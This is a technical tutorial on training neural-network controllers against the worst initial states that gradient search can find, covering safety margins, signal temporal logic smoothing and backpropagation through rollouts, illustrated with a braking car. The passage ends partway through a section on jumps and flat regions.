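# Worst-case safety loss: training a controller against the worst initial states that gradient search can find

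## Controllers, initial states and the worst outcome

Worst-case safety training is a family of methods for making automatic controllers safer. A controller, or policy, is a function that takes the observed state of a physical system and returns an action, such as how hard to brake or how much torque to send to a robot's knee. Many controllers today are neural networks, which are functions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as $\theta$. A training program sets the parameters by running the controller in simulation, scoring the result and shifting each parameter a little in the direction that improves the score.

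Controller training usually aims for a good average score, so the resulting controller can be safe from almost every starting point and still crash from a few. In worst-case training, a search procedure looks for the starting points and outside influences that produce the worst violations, usually by following a gradient (the direction in which a numerical measure of danger rises fastest). The training program then adjusts the controller to reduce the violations found. After training, the controller may be safe in every case the search found but still unsafe in one it missed.

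### One run, from start to finish

The state $x$ is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. Time advances in steps, and at each step the next state follows from the current one:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi_\theta(x_t), w_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(x_t)$ is the controller's action in state $x_t$, and $f$ is the dynamics, the physics that turns a state and an action into the next state. The last term, $w_t$, is the disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a patch of ice. The controller can't influence it, but its size has a known limit.

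Applying the rule repeatedly from an initial state $x_0$ produces a rollout, one simulated run of system and controller together (called a trajectory or an episode in some papers). Once the dynamics, the controller and the disturbances are fixed, $x_0$ determines the whole rollout. *Revisiting PGD Attacks for Stability Analysis of Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems* (Havens, Keivan and colleagues, 2022) therefore writes the state at time $t$ as a function of the initial state alone, $x_t = g_t(x_0)$. This notation is very useful in practice because it turns a question about a long, complicated run into a question about a single point, $x_0$.

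The designer must also specify the set $X_0$ of allowed initial states, often as a range for each coordinate. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) defines this set to exclude unsafe states, so every failure has to develop during the run.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a safety property as a requirement that some "bad event" will not occur. The safety margin scores a rollout against this property with a number, because a yes or no would give a search very little information. The margin is positive if the property held, negative if the rollout violated it, and larger in magnitude the further the rollout was from the boundary.

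A speed limit makes a good first case. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a simulated car has to keep its speed below 120 for the first 20 seconds, and the margin is 120 minus the peak speed in that window. One run peaks at 119.6, which gives a margin of about 0.4. Another reaches 120.2 at the 20-second mark, for a margin of about −0.2, and so violates the property. A yes-or-no score would put the first run in the same class as a car that never left the garage, while the margin marks it as a near miss and a promising place to look further. Incidentally, the near-miss car does go over 120 shortly after the window closes. That doesn't count against it, because the margin measures the property as somebody wrote it down and nothing else. (For more complicated requirements, formal languages such as signal temporal logic supply margins in the same spirit.)

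The safety loss $L(\theta, x_0)$ is the negative of the margin, so a larger loss means a worse violation. This sign is convenient because training programs minimise their objective by convention. A loss of −5 means the run was safe with a margin of 5, and a loss of +2 means it failed.

### Mean loss and worst-case loss

Each initial state now has its own loss, and training needs a single number for the whole controller. The usual choice is the mean loss, the average of $L(\theta, x_0)$ over initial states drawn at random from $X_0$. Averaging over random samples is the standard recipe in deep learning generally, where it goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, as *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) notes before turning to a search for counterexamples. The alternative is the worst-case loss:

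$$W(\theta) = \max_{x_0 \in X_0} L(\theta, x_0)$$

If there are disturbances, the maximum is taken over them as well. If $W(\theta)$ is below zero, the controller is safe from every allowed initial state, and if it is above zero, the controller fails from at least one of them.

The two numbers can disagree wildly. Suppose a controller stops a vehicle 5 m short of an obstacle from everywhere in $X_0$, except for one part in 100,000 of the set, from which it overshoots by 10 m. Its mean loss is

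$$0.99999 \times (-5) + 0.00001 \times 10 = -4.99985$$

A flawless controller would have a mean loss of −5, so the crash raises the mean by 0.15 mm, while it raises the worst-case loss from −5 to +10. A change to $\theta$ that widened the margin by 0.2 mm everywhere else and left the crash alone would lower the mean by more than repairing the crash completely, so a training program that minimises the mean can favour that change over the repair.

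A larger penalty for crashing would not make the failing states appear more often in training. Multiplying the penalty for an overshoot by a million would noticeably change the exact mean, but a training program has only the average over a batch of sampled initial states. A batch of 1,000 includes one of the failing states about 1% of the time, and the larger penalty changes the average only in those batches. In the other 99%, the average is the same as it would be for the flawless controller.

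Training on an average can also neglect states that are hard rather than rare. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch between safe control, which aims to cover every state that could be made safe, and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), which optimises an expected return over a distribution the user picked. Its example is driving in varied weather. Staying safe at high speed is harder on ice than on a dry road, so if the training program draws the weather uniformly, the policy learns more slowly in snowstorms and ends up driving worse in them. This happens even though snowstorms aren't rare in training, because the average lets good results on sunny days make up for bad ones in the snow.

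How much one part in 100,000 matters depends on how much harm a failure does and how many runs there will be. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. For that company, the car does more harm than good if it fails more than once per 100 million miles, so a failure rate of one in 100,000 would be far too high.

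So the training problem becomes

$$\min_\theta \max_{x_0 \in X_0} L(\theta, x_0)$$

This minimax form is old. Robust control, which deals with systems whose dynamics the designer does not fully know, also takes a minimax approach to the worst case, as *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) points out. The controller is fixed first, and the maximisation then finds the worst initial state for that controller. If $\theta$ changes, the worst state may be entirely different, so the maximisation has to start again.

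The worst-case loss also has drawbacks. It ignores probability, so an initial state that occurs once a century counts as much as one that occurs every day. If $X_0$ contains even one initial state from which no controller could stay safe, $W$ stays above zero however the controller is trained. The largest drawback is that we can't compute $W$ directly, because a simulator returns $L$ for one initial state at a time and $X_0$ usually contains infinitely many.

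### Finding a failure and failing to find one

Random testing estimates $W$ by running the controller from randomly drawn initial states and keeping the worst result. If the controller fails from one in 100,000 initial states, a test of 10,000 runs will miss every failure about 90% of the time, and a test of 100,000 runs will still do so about 37% of the time. It takes about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

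Uesato and colleagues met nearly this situation with a simulated humanoid. The agent's task was to stand without falling, the initial state was a configuration of its joints, and a failure was any moment at which its head dropped below a set height. They evaluated five trained agents, and the median one fell once in 110,000 episodes. Seeing a single fall with 95% probability would have required over 300,000 random episodes, which is more than the agent's whole training had used and more than few people would run as a test. They also compared 50 humanoid agents from different stages of training. By the end of random evaluation, 36 had not fallen once, so the evaluators could not tell which of those were more likely to fall. Uesato and colleagues could run enough episodes in simulation to measure the true rate, but they could not have done so with a physical robot.

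In many dimensions, a failing region can be wide in every coordinate and still fill a tiny fraction of the volume. A square that covers one part in 100,000 of a larger square has sides about 0.3% as long, but in ten dimensions a region that fills the same fraction can span almost a third of the range of every coordinate. The speed-limit example above has ten inputs, seven settings for the throttle and three for the brake. Regions can also be thin in some directions and long in others, and *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) gives this as the reason for supplementing uniform samples with ones found by search. *Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) similarly uses an adversarial search, because training on sampled initial states can leave others with a negative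 margin, and then continues training on the states the search finds.

A directed search can be far more efficient than random draws. It still evaluates only finitely many initial states, $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$, and the best it can report is the highest loss among them, the found worst case:

$$\hat{W}(\theta) = \max_{i} L(\theta, x^{(i)}) \le W(\theta)$$

$\hat{W}$ can't exceed $W$, because a maximum over some of the states can't exceed the maximum over all of them. If $\hat{W}$ is above zero, so is $W$, and the controller is unsafe. Anyone can check this by rerunning the simulation from the state that gave $\hat{W}$. That state is a counterexample, and researchers call the search for one falsification. If $\hat{W}$ is below zero, $W$ may also be below zero, or it may be +10 because of a state that the search missed.

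Havens and colleagues explain the asymmetry for a related problem, checking whether a system settles to rest from every initial state in a region. A single initial state whose rollout ends too far from rest refutes the claim, and they can find one without solving the maximisation exactly. Confirming the claim requires the global maximum, but the objective generally has many peaks, and there is no strong theoretical guarantee that a gradient method will reach the highest. For that reason, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, class falsification among the methods that find bugs effectively but give weaker guarantees than verification, which aims to prove that a program meets its specification.

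A search that finds no failures tells us nothing about $W$, but some searches do tell us how common failures are. If 300,000 independent random runs all end safely, we can say with 95% confidence that failures take up less than about one part in 100,000 of $X_0$, and Corso and colleagues are right that confidence grows with further sampling. But a region of one part in a million could still contain a crash of any severity. A gradient search that finds no failures doesn't even show that failures are rare, because the points along its path aren't independent random draws. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) compares random disturbances with a deliberately designed one, and concludes that even exhaustive random simulation cannot certify a neural-network control system as safe.

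This matters even more when the search is part of a training program, because the program can directly reduce only $\hat{W}$, the value the search finds. If $\hat{W}$ falls, the controller may have improved, or its remaining failures may have moved to places where this search does poorly, and we can't tell which from $\hat{W}$ alone. Ruling out the second possibility requires an upper bound on $W$. Finding one is a job for a verifier, a program that proves a condition for a whole region of states at once.

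### A car and a wall

A small example makes these quantities easy to check by hand. A car drives straight at a wall. Its state is its distance $p$ from the wall and its speed $v$, and there are no disturbances. The controller holds the speed constant until the distance is $k$, then brakes at 5 m/s² until the car stops. If the car starts closer than $k$, it brakes immediately. The controller's only parameter is $k$, so $\theta = k$.

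From initial state $(p_0, v_0)$ the brakes come on at distance $\min(p_0, k)$ from the wall, with the car still at speed $v_0$. Stopping takes $v_0/5$ seconds at an average speed of $v_0/2$, so the car covers $v_0^2/10$ metres while it brakes. The safety margin is the gap that remains:

$$\min(p_0, k) - \frac{v_0^2}{10}$$

A negative value means the car hits the wall, and the size of the value is the extra road the car would have needed. The safety loss is the same expression with the sign reversed.

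The allowed set $X_0$ contains every combination of an initial distance from 20 to 40 m and an initial speed from 5 to 15 m/s. Training starts from $k = 18$ m. With this value, a car that begins 30 m from the wall at 10 m/s cruises for 1.2 seconds until it reaches the 18 m mark. It then brakes for 2 seconds over the next 10 m and stops with a safety margin of 8 m.

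## Turning a safety property into a differentiable loss

The braking car is simple enough to have a formula for its margin. For most systems, a program has to compute the margin from the list of states that the simulator returns. If the property is "never touch the obstacle", the program can use the signed distance $d(x_t)$, which is the distance from the system to the obstacle's surface, positive outside the obstacle and negative inside. The smallest signed distance over the run is the margin, usually written $\rho$:

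$$\rho = \min_t d(x_t), \qquad L = -\rho$$

*Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) scores simulated robots in much the same way. If a robot has to keep its centre of mass above a threshold, a state's score is the height of the centre of mass minus the threshold, and the run's score is the lowest of any state in it.

This table shows the second-by-second states of the car that starts 30 m from the wall at 10 m/s and brakes from 18 m.

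| Time (s) | Distance $p$ (m) | Speed $v$ (m/s) | $p - 5$ | $2 - v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 | 25 | −8 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 15 | −8 |
| 2 | 11.6 | 6 | 6.6 | −4 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 1 | 3.1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 2 |

The smallest distance is 8.0 m, which agrees with the formula.

If the simulator stops the car at the wall, the signed distance is zero for both a gentle bump and a violent crash, so the simulated car has to be able to drive through the wall. The minimum also covers only the recorded states. At 15 m/s and one state per second, the car moves 15 m between them and could pass through a narrow obstacle without any of them showing contact.

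### Signal temporal logic

Many requirements depend on order or timing, such as "slow down before you get close". Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for these. *Robust Counterexample-guided Optimization for Planning from Differentiable Temporal Logic* (Dawson and Fan, 2022) uses a version of STL in which the smallest formula is a predicate, an inequality $\mu(x) \ge 0$ about the state. Larger formulas combine smaller ones with "not", "and" and "until". The words "or", "eventually" and "always" can be defined from those three. For example, "always A" means "not eventually not A". A temporal word can also carry a time interval, such as "between 10 and 20 seconds from now".

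Each construction has a rule for its margin:

- The margin of a predicate at step $t$ is $\mu(x_t)$.
- "Not A" has the margin of A with the sign reversed.
- "A and B" has the smaller of the two margins, and "A or B" has the larger.
- "Always A" has the smallest margin of A over the time interval.
- "Eventually A" has the largest margin of A over the time interval.
- "A until B" needs a step at which B holds, with A holding up to that step. For each candidate step, take the smaller of B's margin there and A's lowest margin so far. The largest of these numbers is the margin.

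For the requirement "the car always stays at least 5 m from the wall, and eventually slows to 2 m/s or less", the margin of the "always" part is the smallest value in the $p - 5$ column, 3.0. The margin of the "eventually" part is the largest value in the $2 - v$ column, 2. The "and" takes the smaller of the two, so the margin of the whole formula is 2.

An example of an "until" formula is "stay at least 10 m away until the speed is 7 m/s or less". The margins of the speed condition are −3, −3, 1, 6 and 7, and the lowest distance margins up to each state are 20, 10, 1.6, −1.9 and −2.0. The smaller number in each pair is −3, −3, 1, −1.9 and −2.0. The formula's margin is the largest of these, 1, which comes from the state at 2 seconds. The car comes within 10 m after that, but the requirement allows this because the car has already slowed to below 7 m/s.

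### Where the gradient of a minimum goes

A minimum has a derivative almost everywhere, but the derivative is not very informative. It is 1 with respect to the smallest value and 0 with respect to the others, so only one time step gets any gradient. In the $p - 5$ column, that is the last step, although the step before it is only 0.1 m further from the wall.

Kogkalidis (2026), in *Backward through Time, Algebraically*, tried training with several ways of scoring temporal formulas and found that progress was extremely slow. With hard minima and maxima, one condition at one time step received all of the gradient, however long the run or complicated the formula. His test adjusted the values in the run directly, so the other values didn't change. This is less of a problem for a controller, because the distance at the worst step depends on every earlier action through the dynamics, so the gradient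 reaches those actions too.

The gradient still carries no information about near misses at other times. Suppose a drone passes one tree with 0.10 m to spare and a second with 0.11 m. The gradient depends only on the first gap, so an update may widen it by narrowing the second, and the next update may do the reverse.

The standard remedy is a smooth maximum:

$$\widetilde{\max}(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \frac{1}{c} \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{c x_i}$$

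The logarithm is natural, and $c$ is a positive number that sets how sharp the approximation is. The smooth minimum is the negative of the smooth maximum of the negated inputs. Dawson and Fan trace the use of this approximation in STL to Pant, Abbas and Mangharam (2017). *Back-propagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone, 2020) then expressed the margin of an STL formula as a computation graph, a record of elementary operations that lets standard software compute derivatives automatically. For "until", this method takes time proportional to the square of the run's length, according to Dawson and Fan, whose own implementation takes time proportional to the length.

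The derivative of the smooth maximum with respect to $x_i$ is

$$\frac{e^{c x_i}}{\sum_j e^{c x_j}}$$

These are the softmax weights. They are all positive and add up to 1, so every time step gets a share of the gradient, and the steps nearest the maximum get the most. For a smooth minimum, the smallest values get the largest shares. Applied to the $p - 5$ column with $c = 1$, the last two steps get 52% and 47% of the gradient, and nearly all of the remaining 1% goes to the step at 2 seconds. However, the smooth minimum gives a margin of 2.34, while the true margin is 3.0. With $c = 10$ the margin is 2.97, which is much closer, and the last two steps get 73% and 27% of the gradient.

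The size of the error is easy to bound. Let $M$ be the true maximum. The sum contains the term $e^{cM}$, and none of its $n$ terms is larger, so it lies between $e^{cM}$ and $n e^{cM}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $c$ gives

$$M \le \widetilde{\max}(x_1, \dots, x_n) \le M + \frac{\log n}{c}$$

For 100 steps and $c = 10$, the error can be as large as 0.46, or 46 cm if the margin is in metres. It reaches that size only when all 100 values are equal.

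A larger $c$ reduces the error but concentrates the gradient on the steps with the smallest margins. To guarantee an error below 5 cm over 100 steps, we need a $c$ of about 92. A step whose margin is 5 cm above the worst then gets a hundredth of the worst step's weight. The smooth minimum would still be useful for the drone, since its two gaps differ by 1 cm. If they differed by 10 cm, it would be little better than the hard minimum.

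### Which way the error falls

A smooth minimum is never above the true minimum, so it understates the margin of "always". A positive smooth margin therefore guarantees a positive true margin, but a negative one can be a false alarm. For example, a car that waits 0.4 m from the wall for 100 steps has a true margin of 0.4 m, but with $c = 10$ its smooth margin is about −0.06 m. Kogkalidis explains that, in general, every further step on which the condition holds lowers the score of "always", and after enough of them the score turns negative.

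For "eventually", the error is more dangerous because a smooth maximum is never below the true one, so it overstates the margin. If a car has to slow to 2 m/s at some point and drives at 2.3 m/s for all 100 steps, the true margin is −0.3, but the smooth margin is +0.16, which counts as a success. An "until" contains both a minimum and a maximum, so its smooth margin can err in either direction.

Kogkalidis' repair is an operator called mellowmax, which divides the sum by $n$ before taking the logarithm. A condition with the same margin at every step then keeps that margin however long the run lasts, and the softmax weights don't change. (He first tried averaging the values with softmax weights, but that average can fall when one of its inputs rises. With $c = 1$, the average of 3 and 0 is 2.86, and the average of 3 and 1 is 2.76.)

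Mellowmax makes "eventually" cautious because it is never above the true maximum. The corresponding minimum is never below the true minimum, so it makes "always" optimistic. Suppose a vehicle is 0.3 m inside an obstacle at one step out of 100 and 5 m clear at all the others. With $c = 10$, the mellowmax version of the minimum is +0.16 m, so the trajectory is scored as safe despite the collision. The original smooth minimum is the safer choice for "never touch the obstacle".

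A designer can smooth the minimum and the maximum in different ways. *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) offers two smooth minima and two smooth maxima. The original smooth minimum for "always" and mellowmax for "eventually" both understate the margin. This holds as long as "not" applies only to single predicates, because negating a larger formula would turn an understatement into an overstatement. Whichever smoothing the search uses, recomputing the margin with hard minima and maxima takes almost no compute, and an initial state is a counterexample only if its hard margin is negative.

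### Units, penalties and task costs

The worked formula's margin of 2 was the smaller of a speed term of 2 m/s and a distance term of 3.0 m, so it depends on the choice of units. The car is stationary at 4 seconds and would still be stationary if it had braked a little earlier, so the speed term has zero gradient with respect to the braking distance $k$. With speed in m/s, the speed term sets the margin, and this margin provides no gradient for changing $k$. With speed in km/h, the speed term is 7.2, so the distance term sets the margin, and every extra metre of $k$ adds a metre to it.

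Dividing each predicate by a typical scale removes the dependence on units. Here we could use $(p - 5)/5$ and $(2 - v)/2$. By choosing the scales, the designer decides how many metres count as much as one metre per second, a safety judgement that can't be derived mathematically.

Another choice is whether the loss should keep rewarding extra margin once the system is safe. Leung and colleagues use a penalty that is flat beyond a required margin $m$:

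$$\max(0, m - \rho)$$

The flat penalty is often sensible in training, because stopping 12 m from a wall is little better than stopping 8 m from it, and once the controller has reached the required margin, training can improve its performance on the task instead. But the flat part is a serious obstacle for an adversary. With $m = 1$ m, the penalty for the car above is zero and stays zero if the car starts slightly faster, so a gradient search has no direction to follow. The raw margin falls steadily as the initial speed rises, which leads the search towards 15 m/s, where the car needs 4.5 m more road than it has. It therefore makes sense to search with the raw margin even if training uses the flat penalty.

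A controller that maximises safety and nothing else may simply refuse to move, so designers add a cost for the task with a small weight $\lambda$:

$$J = -\rho + \lambda J_{\text{other}}$$

For a satellite approaching a target, Dawson and Fan set $J_{\text{other}}$ to the total impulse of the thrusters in newton-seconds and its weight $\lambda$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$. The satellite has a mass of 500 kg, so changing its speed by one metre per second takes 500 newton-seconds and adds 0.025 to the loss. Their formula requires the satellite to come within 0.1 m of the target, so the margin can never exceed 0.1. A speed change of one metre per second therefore raises the loss as much as giving up a quarter of the maximum margin.

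If the adversary maximises $J$ as well, it can succeed by finding initial states that merely waste fuel. With a smooth minimum, it can also raise the loss by making the car wait longer in a safe place. At $c = 10$, a run with 100 steps at its closest distance has a loss 0.46 higher than a run with only one such step and the rest far away, although both get equally close to the obstacle. Giving the adversary only $-\rho$ removes the first problem, and increasing $c$ reduces the second.

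Some high losses come from real violations but are still useless for training. Xiong and colleagues limit the size of their perturbations because otherwise a search can return states that are unrealistic or that no controller could defend against.

### Linear temporal logic and a differentiable simulator

*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) makes temporal requirements differentiable without using an STL margin. It uses linear temporal logic, which, like STL, has "always", "eventually" and "until", but has no time intervals. A run either satisfies a formula in this logic or doesn't.

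Their main objection to STL is that its margin depends on the whole run, while many reinforcement learning algorithms predict future reward from the current state alone. Adding the history to the state would solve this, but for a four-legged robot with 37 state variables and runs of 1,024 steps, the state would grow to almost 38,000 numbers. Differentiating through the entire run is also possible, but they consider those gradients unreliable beyond roughly 100 steps.

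Instead, software translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that moves between a finite number of states according to which conditions hold at each time step. Its current state records everything about the past that is needed to check the formula. A run satisfies the formula if the automaton visits certain accepting states infinitely often, so the controller is rewarded in those states. This reward matches the formula accurately but is very hard to learn from, because it is zero almost everywhere and has no gradient, since the automaton jumps between states.

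Bozkurt and colleagues smooth out the jumps by replacing each yes-or-no condition $g(x) > 0$ with a probability:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-g(x)}}$$

These probabilities determine how likely each move of the automaton is. The program keeps a probability for every automaton state and updates them all by matrix multiplication at each time step. The reward is proportional to the total probability of the accepting states. Every operation has a derivative, and a differentiable simulator connects the reward to the controller's actions.

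Their introductory example is another braking car, which starts at 10 m/s and brakes at a constant rate. It has to stop in one of two parking areas, 10 to 20 m or 30 to 40 m away, without entering the grass between them. It succeeds if it brakes at between 2.5 and 5 m/s². The smooth reward follows the yes-or-no reward closely except near those two limits, where it replaces the jumps with slopes. Over most of the range the slope is tiny, so noise in the gradient can easily push the learner in the wrong direction. The simulator's gradients help here because they are less noisy than estimates from random trials. An STL margin would also be flat over part of the range. Any car that brakes more gently than 2 m/s² crosses the middle of the grass, 5 m from either edge, so the margin of "never on the grass" is −5 m for all of them.

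The main experiments used one cart with a pole and three robots with legs. The legged robots had to keep their bodies above a critical height at all times, return repeatedly to a safer height, reach a target speed and then stop. Bozkurt and colleagues compared SHAC and AHAC, which use the simulator's gradients, with PPO and SAC, two standard algorithms that don't. They ran each algorithm with five random seeds for up to 100 million steps. The score, from 0 to 1, is a proxy for the probability of satisfying the formula. On the cart and the one-legged robot, the gradient-based algorithms passed 0.8 within 20 million steps. On the cart, SAC learned nothing useful with any seed, even after 100 million steps, and PPO failed with one seed. On the one-legged robot, PPO needed all 100 million steps to converge.

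The comparison changes both the algorithm and the use of gradients, so by itself it can't show that the smooth reward was responsible. An ablation gives good evidence that the smooth reward mattered. When SHAC and AHAC trained on the yes-or-no reward instead, they did much worse in every environment, mostly worse than PPO and SAC, and they found no reasonable controller for the two-legged and four-legged robots.

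The soft probabilities have the same weakness over long runs as the smooth minimum. If $g(x)$ is 5 at every step, the condition always holds, but its soft probability is 0.993 at each step and only about 0.1% over 1,024 steps. If $g(x)$ is 10 at every step, the probability over the whole run is about 95%. Whether a safe run gets a high probability therefore depends on the units of $g$ and the steepness of the curve. Bozkurt and colleagues measured lengths in centimetres, which suited their tasks. They warn that a steeper curve can make training unstable, while a shallower one can interfere with correctness.

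The paper also bounds the gap between the smooth and the yes-or-no return, but the bound looks too optimistic. The proof assumes that in the worst case the soft labels get every condition wrong at once, so the bound tightens as the number of conditions grows. But for a formula such as "eventually A or B", a mistake about either condition is enough to move the automaton to an accepting state.

Their training objective is also the expected return over random initial states, so a score above 0.8 measures average performance and does not bound the worst-case loss.

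## Computing the gradient with respect to the initial state

The loss now has a derivative with respect to every state in a rollout, but an adversary searching over initial states can change only the first. To raise the loss, it needs $\nabla_{x_0} L$, the rate at which the loss changes with each coordinate of the initial state, including the effect of the resulting changes in all later states.

### From the end of the run back to the start

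Suppose we shift the state at time $t$ by a small amount $\delta$. One step later the shift has become approximately $A_t \delta$, where

$$A_t = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\,\frac{\partial \pi_\theta}{\partial x}$$

Here $u$ is the action. The first term is the effect of the physics alone on the shift, and the second is the effect of the controller's response to the shift. This matrix is the Jacobian of the closed loop, meaning the system and controller together.

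We could multiply these matrices from the start of the run to the end. But the loss is a single number, so starting at the end takes much less work. Let the costate $q_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $x_t$, including its effect through every later state. At the last step there are no later states, so $q_T$ is simply $\partial L / \partial x_T$. At every earlier step,

$$q_t = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} + A_t^\top q_{t+1}$$

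The first term is the direct effect of $x_t$ on the loss, and the second is its indirect effect through the next state. After $T$ steps backward we reach $q_0$, the gradient we want. This method is called backpropagation through time.

Havens and colleagues use the squared distance from rest at the end of the run as the loss. The recursion therefore starts from $q_T = 2x_T$ and continues with $q_t = A_t^\top q_{t+1}$, because the earlier states don't directly affect the loss. A safety loss with a smooth minimum has a direct term at every step. With a hard minimum, the only direct term is at the worst step $t^*$, so the chain contains $t^*$ Jacobians however long the run continues.

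The same costates give the gradient for the controller's parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\,\frac{\partial \pi_\theta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} q_{t+1}$$

Each term combines the effect of $\theta$ on one action with the effect of that action on the loss. One backward pass therefore computes both the gradient in $x_0$, which the adversary uses to increase the loss, and the gradient in $\theta$, which the training program uses to decrease it. Replacing the bracket with $\partial f / \partial w$ and dropping the sum gives the gradient with respect to the disturbance at a single step.

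In *Backpropagating Through Simulation*, Deng (2026) writes the gradient for $\theta$ as a forward recursion for the matrix $\partial x_t / \partial \theta$. For a robot with 37 state variables and a controller with a million parameters, this matrix has 37 million entries, while the costate has 37. Standard software therefore evaluates the recursion in reverse, which requires keeping the whole run in memory.

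The braking car needs only two stages, since the chain rule works for stages of any length. From (30, 10) with $k = 18$, the car first cruises from $(p, v)$ to $(k, v)$, then brakes from $(p, v)$ to $(p - v^2/10,\ 0)$. The Jacobians are

$$A_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -v/5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The loss is the negative of the final distance, so $q_2 = (-1, 0)$. Multiplying by $A_1^\top$ with $v = 10$ gives $q_1 = (-1, 2)$, and multiplying by $A_0^\top$ gives $q_0 = (0, 2)$. The loss gradient is therefore 0 in $p_0$ and 2 in $v_0$. Starting further from the wall only lengthens the cruise, while each extra metre per second reduces the final distance by about 2 m. Differentiating the formula $v_0^2/10 - k$ gives the same answer.

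The parameter $k$ enters the calculation once, as the car's distance at the end of the cruise. The costate for distance is −1 at that point, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $k$ is also −1, which means that braking a metre earlier gains the car a metre of distance.

### Finite differences

Many simulators provide no derivatives. In that case we can shift each coordinate of the initial state in turn by a small $\varepsilon$ and rerun the simulation:

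$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_0^{(j)}} \approx \frac{L(x_0 + \varepsilon e_j) - L(x_0)}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $e_j$ is 1 in coordinate $j$ and 0 elsewhere. For $n$ state dimensions this takes $n + 1$ rollouts. The car has two state dimensions, so it takes three. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ their losses are −8, −8 and −7.799, which gives an estimated gradient of (0, 2.01). The extra 0.01 comes from the curvature of the loss. A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces this error, but if $\varepsilon$ is too small, rounding errors are larger than the difference in losses.

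The method works with any black-box simulator, and the number of rollouts it needs doesn't depend on what the controller takes as input. Havens and colleagues applied it to a pendulum whose controller received two camera images, 42,336 values in all. The pendulum's state has only two coordinates, angle and angular velocity, so each gradient took three rollouts. Backpropagation would have required the derivative of every pixel with respect to the state.

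A backward pass usually takes a few times as much compute as a rollout, regardless of dimension. Finite differences take about as much compute when the initial state has only a few coordinates, and their rollouts can run in parallel. They are impractical for $\theta$, because a controller with a million parameters would need a million and one rollouts per gradient.

### A hundred Jacobians in a row

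The costate at the start of the run contains a product of Jacobians, one for each step between the initial state and the violation. Over a hundred steps, a deviation grows by a factor of about $8 \times 10^7$ if each step multiplies it by 1.2, and shrinks to about $3 \times 10^{-5}$ of its original size if each step multiplies it by 0.9. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) traces both outcomes to the eigenvalues of the Jacobians, which are the factors by which a step stretches or shrinks deviations in particular directions.

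The gradient may vanish and still be accurate, because a good controller steers different initial states towards the same path, and after a while the starting point hardly matters. A vanishing gradient still hinders the search, so Havens and colleagues warn against too long a run. Rescaling the gradient restores its length but not the information lost to rounding. For example, with a gradient of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and a step of 0.001, two losses near 1 differ by $3 \times 10^{-8}$, which single-precision arithmetic can't resolve.

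An exploding gradient can also be correct but useless. Suppose the loss varies by at most 10 m over $X_0$, and its slope at some point is $8 \times 10^7$. The loss can't keep rising at that rate for more than about a ten-millionth of a metre, so the gradient can't be used to predict the loss a centimetre away.

Metz and colleagues saw this in a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. Over a few time steps, the loss was a smooth function of the controller's parameters. Over longer runs, it became jagged, and the variance of the gradient across random seeds grew exponentially with the number of steps. Averaging the loss over seeds made it look smooth again, but the gradients for individual seeds remained enormous.

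Deng's remedy is to cut the run into segments and stop the gradient at each boundary. Later rewards enter the loss either as constants or through a critic, a neural network that predicts them from the segment's last state. This suits controller training, because every segment still provides a gradient for its own actions, but it is much less suitable for an adversary. If a crash happens at step 300 and the program cuts the chain every 50 steps, constants carry no gradient from the crash back to $x_0$. A critic does carry one, but that gradient is only as accurate as the derivative of the critic's prediction. In Deng's tests of controller training, the critic version collapsed at short segment lengths, while the version with constants degraded gradually.

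Another approach keeps the connection to $x_0$. In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) treat the intermediate states as free variables and penalise any mismatch between one state and the next. For linear dynamics with an eigenvalue $|\lambda| > 1$ that the actions can excite, they prove that the curvature of the ordinary rollout loss grows at least as fast as $|\lambda|^{2(T-1)}$. With $\lambda = 1.2$ and $T = 100$, this factor is about $5 \times 10^{15}$, so stable gradient steps have to shrink accordingly. With free intermediate states, the curvature has a bound that doesn't depend on $T$.

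The method was designed for planning actions, but an adversary could also use it to optimize the initial state. The sequence of states isn't a real run until every mismatch is gone, so the adversary would have to rerun the simulation from the $x_0$ it found before counting a failure.

### Jumps and flat regions

The braking car has a well-behaved gradient because we computed the exact moment it starts to brake. Suppose the controller checks its distance only every quarter of a second. A car starting from (30, 10) covers 2.5 m between checks, so it passes 20 m without braking, first brakes at 17.5 m, and stops 7.5 m from the wall.

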